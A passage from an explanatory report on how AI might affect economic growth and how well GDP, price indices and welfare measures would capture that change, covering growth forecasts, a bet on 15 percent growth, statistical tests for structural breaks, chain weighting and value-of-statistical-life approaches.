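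Besiroglu replied to such arguments that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, because displaced workers would move to those tasks and investors would try hardest to automate whatever was holding production back. Potlogea and Ho also found large effects from partial automation in GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. In its default version, annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In a version with added obstacles, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

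There are good reasons to distrust GATE's numbers. The model's recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion committed to the largest announced project. Its default forecast was 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

Clancy pointed out that throughout the twentieth century, displaced workers moved to other tasks and investors always had a reason to automate expensive work, yet growth did not accelerate. He concluded that explosive growth requires either much faster automation than in the past or the automation of everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes bottlenecks. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. The historical record is good evidence about slow, partial automation, but it contains no examples of fast or complete automation.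 Clancy put the chance of explosive growth after such automation at 10 to 20 percent, while Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Clancy also doubted that growth models would hold so far outside the conditions they were built to explain.

Published scenarios for economic growth under AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, ranging from an extra 0.12 percentage points of annual growth to total annual growth of 30 percent or more. The historical trend for the world is 2.07 percent a year.

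### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 two groups bet on whether explosive growth will arrive soon. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms:

- MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year earlier.
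- The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.
- The bet uses the official figures of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and a neutral arbiter decides if the result is unclear or the bureau abandons the series.
- The parties adjust the stakes for inflation and hold no money in escrow.

The comparison with a previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above its old peak, and MacAskill's side would not win.

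At these odds, each bettor breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. Their own estimates presumably lie on either side of that number, but the odds don't show how far apart they are. The bet depends only on real GDP, which could grow at a normal rate while the economy changed radically.

### The latest American figures

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it can be high even when growth over the full year is not. The rate had been 4 percent as recently as the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent at the end of that year (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). It averaged roughly 2 percent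 over the four quarters to September 2026.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, also looks ordinary. In American nonfarm businesses, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and by 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

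The labour share was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It is the only measure in the release that AI may have helped move outside its historical range, although the capital share had been rising long before modern AI.

National averages can also hide larger changes in parts of the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) used payroll records to track employment at 25,000 firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since November 2022, while employment in the least exposed had grown by 2.0 percent a year. Among workers of all ages, employment grew in both groups, by 1.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this, and one study attributes a similar decline in junior hiring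 to remote work.

### Is one indicator outside its past range?

The simplest test compares an indicator's latest value with the highest and lowest on record. The level of GDP sets a new record in most years, so analysts apply the test to growth rates or shares instead. The result depends on which historical period they use. Annual growth of 15 percent would be far above anything in recent American data but below the growth in 1942, when war production raised real GDP by almost a fifth.

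A better version of the test uses an indicator's normal fluctuations to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value as high as the latest one. Chance produces a value above the 95th percentile one time in twenty, so a single such reading is weak evidence of change.

### Are familiar values appearing in a new combination?

Each indicator can stay within its usual range while the combination is unlike anything in the past. Suppose that output has grown by 3 percent in an average year and hours worked by 1 percent, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Now compare two possible years:

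| | Output growth | Growth in hours worked | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boom | 6% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Boom with less work | 6% | −2% | 4.7 |

All four growth rates are 1.5 standard deviations from their averages, so testing each indicator separately would flag neither year. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for the way indicators normally move together. For two indicators with standardized values z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, its square is:

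D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the indicators follow a joint normal distribution, about 29 percent of years would be at least as unusual as the ordinary boom, but only about one year in 77,000 would be at least as unusual as the boom with less work. Real economies produce extreme years more often than a normal distribution implies, so a year like the boom with less work would be more common than this estimate, but still much rarer than one like the ordinary boom.

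Another test uses the convex hull and assumes no distribution. On a chart with one dot for each past year, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots. Any point inside is a weighted average of past years, while a point outside requires extrapolation. Suppose output growth had never exceeded growth in hours by more than 5 percentage points. No weighted average of past years could have a larger gap, so the boom with less work, where the gap is 8 points, lies outside the hull.

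That gap is roughly the growth of labour productivity, so an analyst tracking productivity would have noticed the change without either method. Tests of combinations are more useful for patterns that nobody has thought to track.

Tests of whether an economy has left its historical range become much less informative as the number of indicators grows. With twelve unrelated, normally distributed indicators and 80 past years, an ordinary new year falls outside the convex hull of the past data more than nine times in ten. The Mahalanobis distance for twelve indicators requires estimates of 12 variances and 66 correlations, which are hard to estimate well from 80 observations. Analysts therefore have to choose a few indicators carefully or combine related ones before they test.

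### Has the link to welfare changed?

Neither of these tests uses data on welfare. To find out whether GDP still tracks it, analysts can use a structural-break test, which checks whether the same formula fits the years before and after a given date.

In the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, analysts fit one straight line relating welfare to GDP over all n observations, then fit separate lines before and after the suspected break. If S is the sum of squared errors from the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate lines, the test statistic is:

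F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

A large F means that the separate lines improve the fit by much more than chance would explain. Analysts who don't know the date in advance can test many dates, but they then need a higher threshold, because the largest F among many dates will often look like a break by chance.

The test needs a measure of welfare that does not depend on GDP. If analysts measured welfare mostly by consumer spending, which makes up a large part of GDP, that measure and GDP would keep moving together even if spending no longer made anyone better off. Mortality, time use and survey answers depend less on GDP, though each has weaknesses.

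The test can also take a long time to detect a change. Suppose that GDP growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, that other influences move welfare by the same amount, and that the benefit of each point of growth suddenly halves. Even if analysts knew the old relationship exactly, they would need about 16 years of new data before their estimate differed from it by two standard errors. Data from many regions or countries could shorten the wait if the change reached them at about the same time. Larger swings in growth would also shorten it, but an economy changing that fast would move further before analysts detected the change.

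### The Transformation Tracker

Most current monitoring tests each indicator separately. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Takeoff Tracker, a dashboard of economic change that it has since renamed the Transformation Tracker. The project follows a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that the singularity was not near.

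The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information technology in capital. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth could raise or lower it. Two other signs, how easily capital replaces labour and how much productivity growth is missing from official accounts, are hard to measure regularly. The lab adds measures of output growth, interest rates and energy, among others, for a total of twelve.

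For each indicator, the lab:

1. fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and models how long deviations from the trend tend to last;
2. uses the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories and fits the model again to each, which shows how uncertain the trend is;
3. simulates values for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010;
4. compares a one-year average of the actual data with the same average in the simulations.

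A value from the 80th up to the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. The lab treats a value at or below the 20th percentile as contradictory evidence and anything in between as neutral. The readings of July 1, 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital share; software and research as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
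| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and primary energy use; capital's share along the whole supply chain, both for electronics and for the highest-scoring sector |

In May the lab had found no evidence of transformation on seven indicators, mild evidence on three and strong evidence on two. It found no decisive evidence either time.

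### How much the readings show

With twelve indicators, some false alarms are likely. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, each would have a 5 percent chance of a strong reading. The chance of at least one strong reading would be 46 percent, and the chance of two or more would be about 12 percent. The chance of six or more readings that are at least mild would be only about 2 percent, so the July total of six looks like more than luck. It is less surprising than this calculation suggests, though, because related indicators tend to give false alarms together. Electricity is part of energy use, for instance, and output growth affects both productivity measures.

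The lab's choice of 2010 as the centre also produces high readings when an old trend continues. Suppose a share was 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by half a percentage point a year since, reaching 48 percent in 2026. If normal variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95th percentile around the 2010 value is about 45 percent, so the reading is strong even though the trend has not changed. According to the lab, both series with actual strong readings are continuing their historical upward trends.

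The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence of transformation. That makes the tracker a poor test of whether AI caused a change. The rule is better suited to checking whether GDP is still within its validated range, since a slow trend can eventually take an economy as far from past conditions as a sudden break. But a high reading does not always mean conditions are unfamiliar. Information processing equipment got a mild reading after its share recovered to a level last reached in the early 2000s.

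Delayed and revised data also make a shift harder to detect. In August the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the bureau later raised to 2.2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) reported a record-low labour share of 52.8 percent for the same quarter. Two months later the Bureau of Labor Statistics described 53.0 percent as the lowest in the series, so it must have revised the 52.8 percent figure upwards. The tracker's one-year average reduces noise but is slower to show a change. If quarterly growth jumped from an annual rate of 2 percent to 10 percent, the average would be only 4 percent after the first quarter.

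The tracker also contains no measure of welfare, because the lab designed it to detect AI-driven growth. If all twelve readings were strong, the economy would be unlike that of recent decades, but GDP might still track how well people live, and neutral readings on all twelve would not show that it does. The lab plans to add productivity growth outside the official accounts, which is the missing indicator most relevant to this problem.

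## Real GDP when the goods themselves change

American growth looked ordinary in late 2026, but a growth rate is an average over many goods, and its meaning depends on how statisticians weight them. The economy of 1950 made many typewriters and no smartphones, so nobody can compare its output with today's by counting goods. The standard weights would measure consumers' gains exactly if people's tastes met a certain condition, but real tastes don't, and the resulting error could grow if AI changes which goods exist.

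### How chain weighting works

An older method valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, a satirical forum post, uses electronics to show how much the result depends on which year is chosen. At 1984 prices, the devices people now carry in their pockets would be worth millions of dollars each, so output has grown by several orders of magnitude since then, and electronics account for nearly all the growth. At 2024 prices, the digital devices made before about 2004 were worth almost nothing, so electronics added almost no growth during the internet boom.

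In the 1990s American statisticians switched to chain weighting. They calculate growth from 1984 to 1985 using the prices of those two years, growth from 1985 to 1986 using the prices of those two, and so on, and then multiply the results together. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the growth rate of real consumption as:

g = Σ σᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is that good's share of total spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to real consumption. Real GDP covers more than consumption, but the properties of this formula also apply to it.

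The price weights are easy to justify for small changes. If a shopper is content with how she divides her money, the last pound she spends on food must benefit her about as much as the last pound she spends on concerts. Prices therefore show what a little more of each good is worth to her relative to the others.

For large changes the formula needs a stronger assumption, which is that everyone has the same unchanging preferences and that these are homothetic. People with homothetic preferences divide their budget among goods in the same proportions at every level of wealth. We can then rank bundles of goods by a utility function U with the property that U(kx) = kU(x), so that multiplying every quantity by k multiplies utility by k. Trammell's proof that chain-weighted growth equals growth in U has three steps:

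1. Shoppers who take prices as given buy goods until the ratio of any two prices equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities. Writing Uᵢ for the utility of a little more of good i, each good's share of spending is σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / ΣUⱼxⱼ.
2. Because U(kx) = kU(x), a theorem of Leonhard Euler's gives ΣUⱼxⱼ = U.
3. Substituting both into the growth formula gives g = ΣUᵢxᵢgᵢ / U. The sum on top is the rate at which utility rises as the quantities change, so g is the growth rate of utility.

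Under these conditions, the order in which goods became plentiful doesn't affect total growth, because utility depends only on what people consume now. Growth of 1 percent from one good and 2 percent from another adds up to about 3 percent in either order. Even then, utility only ranks bundles of goods, so doubling it does not mean that life is twice as good.

Nobody's preferences are homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Assuming that preferences are homothetic causes little error over a narrow range of incomes, because budget shares barely change, but they can change a great deal over a wide range. This makes real GDP a candidate for model insufficiency.

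### When the order of changes matters

Without common homothetic preferences, chained growth depends on the route an economy takes as well as on where it ends up. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* gives an extreme case, using the American method of averaging growth at the old and the new prices:

| Year | Price of A | Quantity of A | Price of B | Quantity of B | Chained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
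| 1 | $1 | 10 | $10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $1 | 1 | $10 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 3 | $10 | 1 | $1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 4 | $10 | 10 | $1 | 1 | 25.5 |
| 5 | $1 | 10 | $10 | 1 | 25.5 |

By year 5 the economy is exactly where it began, but its measured output is 25.5 times larger. All the growth comes in the years when people switch towards whichever good is expensive at the time. Measured output doesn't change when only prices change.

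No shopper with stable tastes would behave like this. In year 2 people spend $101 when they could have bought the previous year's bundle for $20, so they must prefer the new bundle. In year 4 they could again have spent $20 to keep the bundle they had, but they spend $101 to return to the original, which implies the opposite preference. In the post, subsidies, mandates and wasteful government purchasing push consumption through the cycle. One commenter adds that traders would buy each good when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive, which would even out prices unless the good was perishable or a service.

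Less extreme cases still produce sizeable errors. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes a toy model in which three countries start and end in identical conditions, but their measured growth ranges from 2 to 3.5 percent. Over 50 years, annual growth of 2 percent would multiply output by 2.7, and 3.5 percent would multiply it by 5.6.

### A new good that lowers growth

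An older example from Trammell has two goods, a fixed population and the utility function U = ln x₁ + x₂. Each further unit of good 1 adds less utility than the one before, while every unit of good 2 adds the same amount. Growth compounds continuously.

1. At first people can make only good 1. Its quantity grows by 2 percent a year, and so does GDP.
2. When x₁ reaches 1, an advance in technology automates all existing production and makes good 2 possible. Productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year for 14 years. People already have as much of good 1 as they want at the going price, so they put all the extra capacity into good 2. GDP grows by 30 percent a year, and at the end people have 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2.
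3. From then on, productivity in good 1 grows by 100 percent a year and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Whenever the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves, so it always takes 1/67 of spending. GDP therefore grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 percent a year.

GDP now grows more slowly than it did before the breakthrough, in an economy that has automated everything. If good 2 had remained impossible, GDP would have grown by 2 percent, then 30 percent, then 100 percent a year. But people would have been much worse off:

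| | With good 2 | Without good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth after year 14 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Utility in year 14 | 66 | 4.2 |
| Utility in year 24 | 76 | 14.2 |

Between years 14 and 24, the boom in good 1 adds 10 units of utility in both economies. For people who already have good 2, this gain is modest, and 1.5 percent a year is a fair measure of it. The growth rate misleads only when someone uses it to decide which economy is better.

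The problem also differs from the better-known difficulty of valuing a new product that people would have bought at a higher price. In this example, good 2 first appears at a price where people want none of it, so the first purchases bring no uncounted benefit, and surveying such benefits would not correct the figures.

Trammell's example of food and string quartets makes the same point with a more gradual change. Food output grows by 5 percent a year throughout. At some point musicians invent the string quartet, and the number of performances then grows by 1 percent a year. Each good can provide only so much utility. There is a limit, for example, to how much anyone enjoys apples on a given day. As food becomes abundant, people shift their spending towards music, and GDP growth gradually falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

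These people have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway, but after enough years their measured GDP is lower than it would have been without the music. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. It would then be lower than in a world that never had music, even though people in both worlds would have exactly the same goods. Their tastes never change, so this example of path dependence doesn't need the odd behaviour of the five-year cycle.

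### Comparing possible futures

Trammell accepts that GDP closely tracks prosperity when we compare countries at a given time, or one country at times that are years, decades or centuries apart. He denies that we can infer much from this about different technology paths, the different sequences of inventions that might still happen. He thinks that if someone could telephone from 2046 to report which of two random futures had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

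He supports this with another hypothetical economy. Food grows by 5 percent a year, string quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and the nth good by 5/n percent. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. Spending eventually concentrates on the slowest-growing good, so long-run GDP growth is 5 percent with one good and 1 percent with five. Each extra good makes people better off but lowers growth, so the most prosperous futures have the slowest GDP growth.

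Yet people living in any one of these futures would find all three familiar correlations. Countries with higher GDP could afford more of whatever goods existed. A recession or a bad harvest would lower GDP and make people worse off in the same year. Over centuries, GDP and prosperity would both rise. A statistician there could collect all the available data and still not learn that inventing more goods would reduce growth.

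All the evidence that GDP tracks welfare comes from the one sequence of inventions that actually happened, though it covers many places and dates. That is enough for judging recessions or comparing countries, but it is less help to a government deciding which kinds of AI development to encourage, because the government is choosing between different sequences of inventions.

The example would matter little if new goods usually grew faster than old ones, as semiconductors did. Trammell suggests two reasons why a path with more new goods could have slower growth. First, a fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among more products, so each product improves more slowly. Second, where producers learn mainly by producing, a new and expensive good may improve slowly at first because they make little of it.

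He also constructs an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited while GDP grows at a constant rate. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are nearly free and unlimited already, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, the output of each good accelerates towards infinity at its own date, and its share of spending falls to zero by then.

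Trammell does not estimate the correlation across technology paths, because that would require probabilities for all the possible paths, and he thinks agreement on those is nearly impossible. His examples prove that the link can fail completely, but his claim that it is weak in practice is a judgement. That judgement affects how to read growth forecasts, including his own forecast of even odds that growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate. MacAskill's side, for example, could lose its bet on 15 percent growth even if the world became astonishingly abundant.

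### Is this ordinary cost disease?

The economist William Baumol described how industries with slow productivity growth, such as live music, take a rising share of spending as other things get cheaper, and so slow overall growth. Economists call this cost disease. One reader of Trammell's two-good example objected that the example shows the same effect with an invention added. Suppose people had always been able to make good 2 but wanted none until they had enough of good 1. If productivity in good 2 grew slowly, GDP growth would slow at the same level of consumption, with or without automation.

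On this view, the result comes from the assumed utility function, in which people's appetite for one good fades but their appetite for the other never does. AI would then resemble earlier gains in productivity, and the past would be a reasonable guide to its effect on GDP. Growth would also stay fast as long as enough people wanted things without limit.

Trammell agreed that the effect was "basically Baumol", with two qualifications. First, people who predict that cost disease will hold back AI-driven growth are usually thinking of work that only humans can do, but the slowdown he describes can happen even after everything is automated. Second, he thought the timing would not be a coincidence, because the technology that automated the old goods would probably also introduce new ones. He would be surprised if new goods cancelled out the whole speed-up, and he noted that they would increase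 growth if their output rose faster than average.

The objection is right that everything depends on preferences, but the past isn't a safe guide because the relevant preferences are how people would divide their spending at levels of consumption nobody has reached. Trammell cites research by James Bessen showing that several important categories of goods took a rising share of GDP as they became more abundant, then a falling share as people had nearly enough of them. This supports the idea that appetites for particular goods fade, but it can't show which goods people will want next or how fast their output will grow.

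### The case for GDP

Whatever its theoretical faults, real GDP closely tracks the broader welfare statistic that Microeconomic Insights described. Jones and Klenow built that statistic in *Beyond GDP?* (2010, revised 2015) by imagining a person who will live an entire life in a country without knowing who they will be there. They asked what fraction of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in another country, such as France.

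In 2005 French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours per person compared with 877 for Americans, and had less inequality. Each of these differences added roughly 10 percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92 percent of the American level.

The correlation between GDP per person and the welfare measure was 0.98, even though the median difference between the two was around 35 percent across the 13 countries with detailed survey data. The correlation can be that high because incomes differ by far more than that between rich and poor countries. Welfare grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent, largely because people lived longer.

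Jones and Klenow's results are better evidence about what GDP omits than about Trammell's problem. Their welfare measure includes real consumption and applies one set of preferences to every country, so any distortion from changing goods would affect both GDP and the welfare measure.

Measures that don't depend on GDP's weights are a better test of whether GDP tracks welfare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists many that improve as GDP per person rises, including life expectancy, infant mortality, schooling and reported life satisfaction. The pattern also holds within countries. European regions with higher GDP per person had longer life expectancy between 2008 and 2019, and American metropolitan areas with higher GDP per person, adjusted for the cost of living, had higher incomes and more plentiful jobs. The Human Development Index also tracks GDP closely, though income is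 one of its components.

People in countries with high GDP consistently live longer and are more satisfied, which suggests that the weights have not distorted GDP badly. But in any given year these countries and regions had access to much the same technology, so their records don't show how well GDP would track welfare after a different set of inventions.

### Valuing life instead of output

Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world, died in the 1830s at 58 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. No quantity of the goods available to him would have helped. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use such cases to argue for a measure of welfare that starts from what people will pay to stay alive instead of adding up goods. That amount should reflect everything that makes life worth living, including new products, clean air and political freedom.

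Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, or VSL. They often estimate it from wages. If workers require an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. Trammell and Jones turn this into a measure of lifetime utility W in three steps:

1. A person who dies loses W. Dividing by the marginal utility of a dollar, written u′, converts that loss into money, so VSL = W/u′.
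2. Rearranging gives W = VSL × u′. The growth rate of W is therefore the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of u′.
3. Nobody can observe u′, but saving gives a clue to how it changes. Let i be the interest rate and ρ the rate at which people discount future utility. People will adjust their saving until u′ grows at the rate ρ − i, because otherwise they would gain by saving a little more or a little less.

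The result is:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index because inflation raises the VSL's growth rate and the interest rate by equal amounts, and the two effects cancel. It also allows for any change in tastes or in the list of goods, both of which cause problems for chain weighting.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 6.0 percent a year, the discount rate at 1 percent and the interest rate at 4.7 percent. These figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. If they assume instead that the VSL rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility grew about fivefold. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to real consumption, implies that it roughly doubled.

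Trammell and Jones found that the answer depends heavily on which interest rate they used. Their baseline adds 1 percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills, because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for their convenience. With a VSL proportional to income, other choices give very different results:

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
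| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

Each additional percentage point, compounded over 84 years, divides the total by about 2.3. At 2 points above the bill rate, the method gives roughly the conventional doubling. At 4 points, it implies that Americans' lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe.

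The results by decade are also a reason for caution. With VSL estimates from census data up to 1980 and a Department of Transportation figure for 2024, the calculation shows lifetime utility growing by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 1.1 percent a year in the 1950s, then falling by 0.5 percent a year after 1980. That would leave Americans about a fifth worse off in 2024 than in 1980. The fall may come from combining estimates made with different methods. Trammell worried in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier version of the calculation, that little could be learned by extending it to the present in this way.

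The gap is more robust for the earlier period. Trammell calculated that even if savers had earned a safe 7 percent a year from 1940 to 1980, far more than Treasury bills paid, lifetime utility would have risen by 61 percent, compared with 46 percent by the usual method. But people may also have become more willing to pay for safety for reasons unrelated to how good their lives were, such as losing faith in an afterlife or coming to see dangerous jobs as riskier. Trammell suspects that several such explanations each account for part of the gap.

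Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, reports that Trammell and Jones suggest the value of a statistical life (VSL) could capture benefits of AI that GDP misses. But the VSL method has also been validated only within a certain range. Wage-based estimates rely on data about people who accept risky work for pay, and an economy with few human workers would provide little of it.

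### Errors in both directions

Defenders of GDP take these results as a sign that it understates progress. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) also cites a study of old Sears catalogues, in which adjusting for quality raised the estimated growth of American goods consumption between 1900 and 1990 from about tenfold to 39-fold. If past errors were mostly understatements, people gained more from growth than the figures show.

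Future errors may not run in the same direction as past ones. Trammell considers a future in which machines make most goods abundant, but GDP grows slowly because people spend most of their money on things in limited supply, such as visits to natural beaches or services they want from a human being. In that future, a government could make measured growth explode by banning the renting of beaches and the sale of human labour. People would lose things they valued, but the growth rate would rise because the slow-growing goods had dropped out of the average.

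## Price indices and productivity statistics with new and free AI goods

Trammell's examples assume that statisticians know every price and quantity. Real statistical offices work from samples of prices and have trouble with goods that are new, free or rapidly improving, as much of what AI produces is. So far, these errors have mostly understated growth. This weakens the link between GDP and welfare, but in the opposite direction from a proxy that keeps rising after people have stopped benefiting.

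### From spending to real output

A statistical office starts with nominal spending, which means spending at current prices, and turns it into real output in four steps:

1. Collect prices. Staff record what sellers charge for thousands of specific items, such as one model of washing machine.
2. Match items. The office compares each item's price with the price of the same item in the previous period, so that a shift towards expensive models doesn't look like inflation.
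3. Adjust for quality. When a new model replaces an old one, the office estimates how much of the price difference reflects better quality. Hedonic adjustment does this by comparing many models to find what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory.
4. Deflate. The office combines the price changes into an index and divides nominal spending by it.

If spending rises by 5 percent and the price index by 3 percent, recorded output rises by about 2 percent. If prices actually rose by 2 percent, output rose by about 3 percent, and recorded growth in labour productivity is too low by the same amount as recorded growth in output.

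Suppose a household spends $1,000 in each of two years. In the second year, a laptop costs the same as before but does the work of one and a half old ones. A free chatbot does the translations that the household used to pay for. The household uses the savings to buy a cleaning robot, a new product for which it would have paid up to $250.

| | Year 1 spending | Year 2 spending | Year 2 goods at year 1 values |
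|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Laptop | $300 | $300 | $450 |
| Translation | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Cleaning robot | – | $100 | $250 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

A statistical office that ignores the laptop's quality finds no change in the prices it can match, so it records zero growth. At year 1 values, the household's goods grew by 40 percent, with the robot valued at its reservation price of $250, the most the household would have paid for it. At year 2 prices, they grew by 25 percent, and the American method of averaging the two gives 32 percent.

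Quality adjustment can recover the laptop's missing $150, but recovering the robot's requires an estimate of the robot's reservation price, which statistical offices don't normally make. Neither technique puts the translations back in the accounts, because nobody sells them any more.

### The price of light

Products change so much over long periods that matching old ones to new ones becomes arbitrary. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers who switch from ships to planes. If they willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to record that the cost of the journey has doubled. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus 1996) avoided this problem by measuring the illumination each lamp produced, a service that has not changed.

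Nordhaus found that traditional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. According to his figures, as presented by the website Human Progress, a worker in 1800 had to work about 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what one candle gives off in 77 hours. The same amount took less than half a second of work in 1992.

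A large error in one price can have a small effect on total output. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, overstating the price of light by a factor of 1,600 understates total output by only about 5 percent after nearly two centuries. Nordhaus's broader suggestion that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output therefore depends on similar errors in the prices of many other goods.

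### The Boskin Commission

In the 1990s the Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission to examine the American consumer price index, which helps determine social security benefits and tax brackets. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the index would overstate rises in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Over 20 years, an error of 1.1 points compounds to about 24 percent. The commission named four main sources:

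- Shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper, while the index prices a fixed basket.
- Shoppers switch to discount stores.
- Statisticians measure improvements in quality badly or not at all.
- New products enter the basket late or never.

The Commerce Department uses components of the consumer price index to calculate real GDP, so part of the index's bias carries over into recorded growth. *Update of Boskin Commission's Estimate of Bias* (2000), by the congressional auditor GAO, reports that after the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its methods, four former commissioners put the remaining bias at 0.73 to 0.9 percentage points and attributed most of it to new products and quality. A better formula can account for substitution between existing goods, but not for how much better a new good is.

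An article in The New York Review of Books reported that the bureau already made large adjustments for quality, and that some economists thought it might be overstating quality improvements by at least as much as the commission thought it was understating them.

### Falling prices for the same AI capability

AI prices are much harder to adjust for quality than those of most earlier products. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, reports that statistical offices treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers. It estimates that the price of running an AI model of a given capability falls by about 94 percent a year.

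To measure American AI output, they estimated how many hours each type of AI chip had run, using data centres' electricity use and the chips' characteristics. They valued those hours at rental prices, which gave spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They had little evidence on how firms divided this computing power between training and running models, so they assumed an even split.

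Next they adjusted for quality. For running models, they tracked the lowest price per token (a fragment of a word) among models in each band of benchmark performance. That price fell by 97 percent a year, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, which reduced the fall to 94 percent. For training, they used an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

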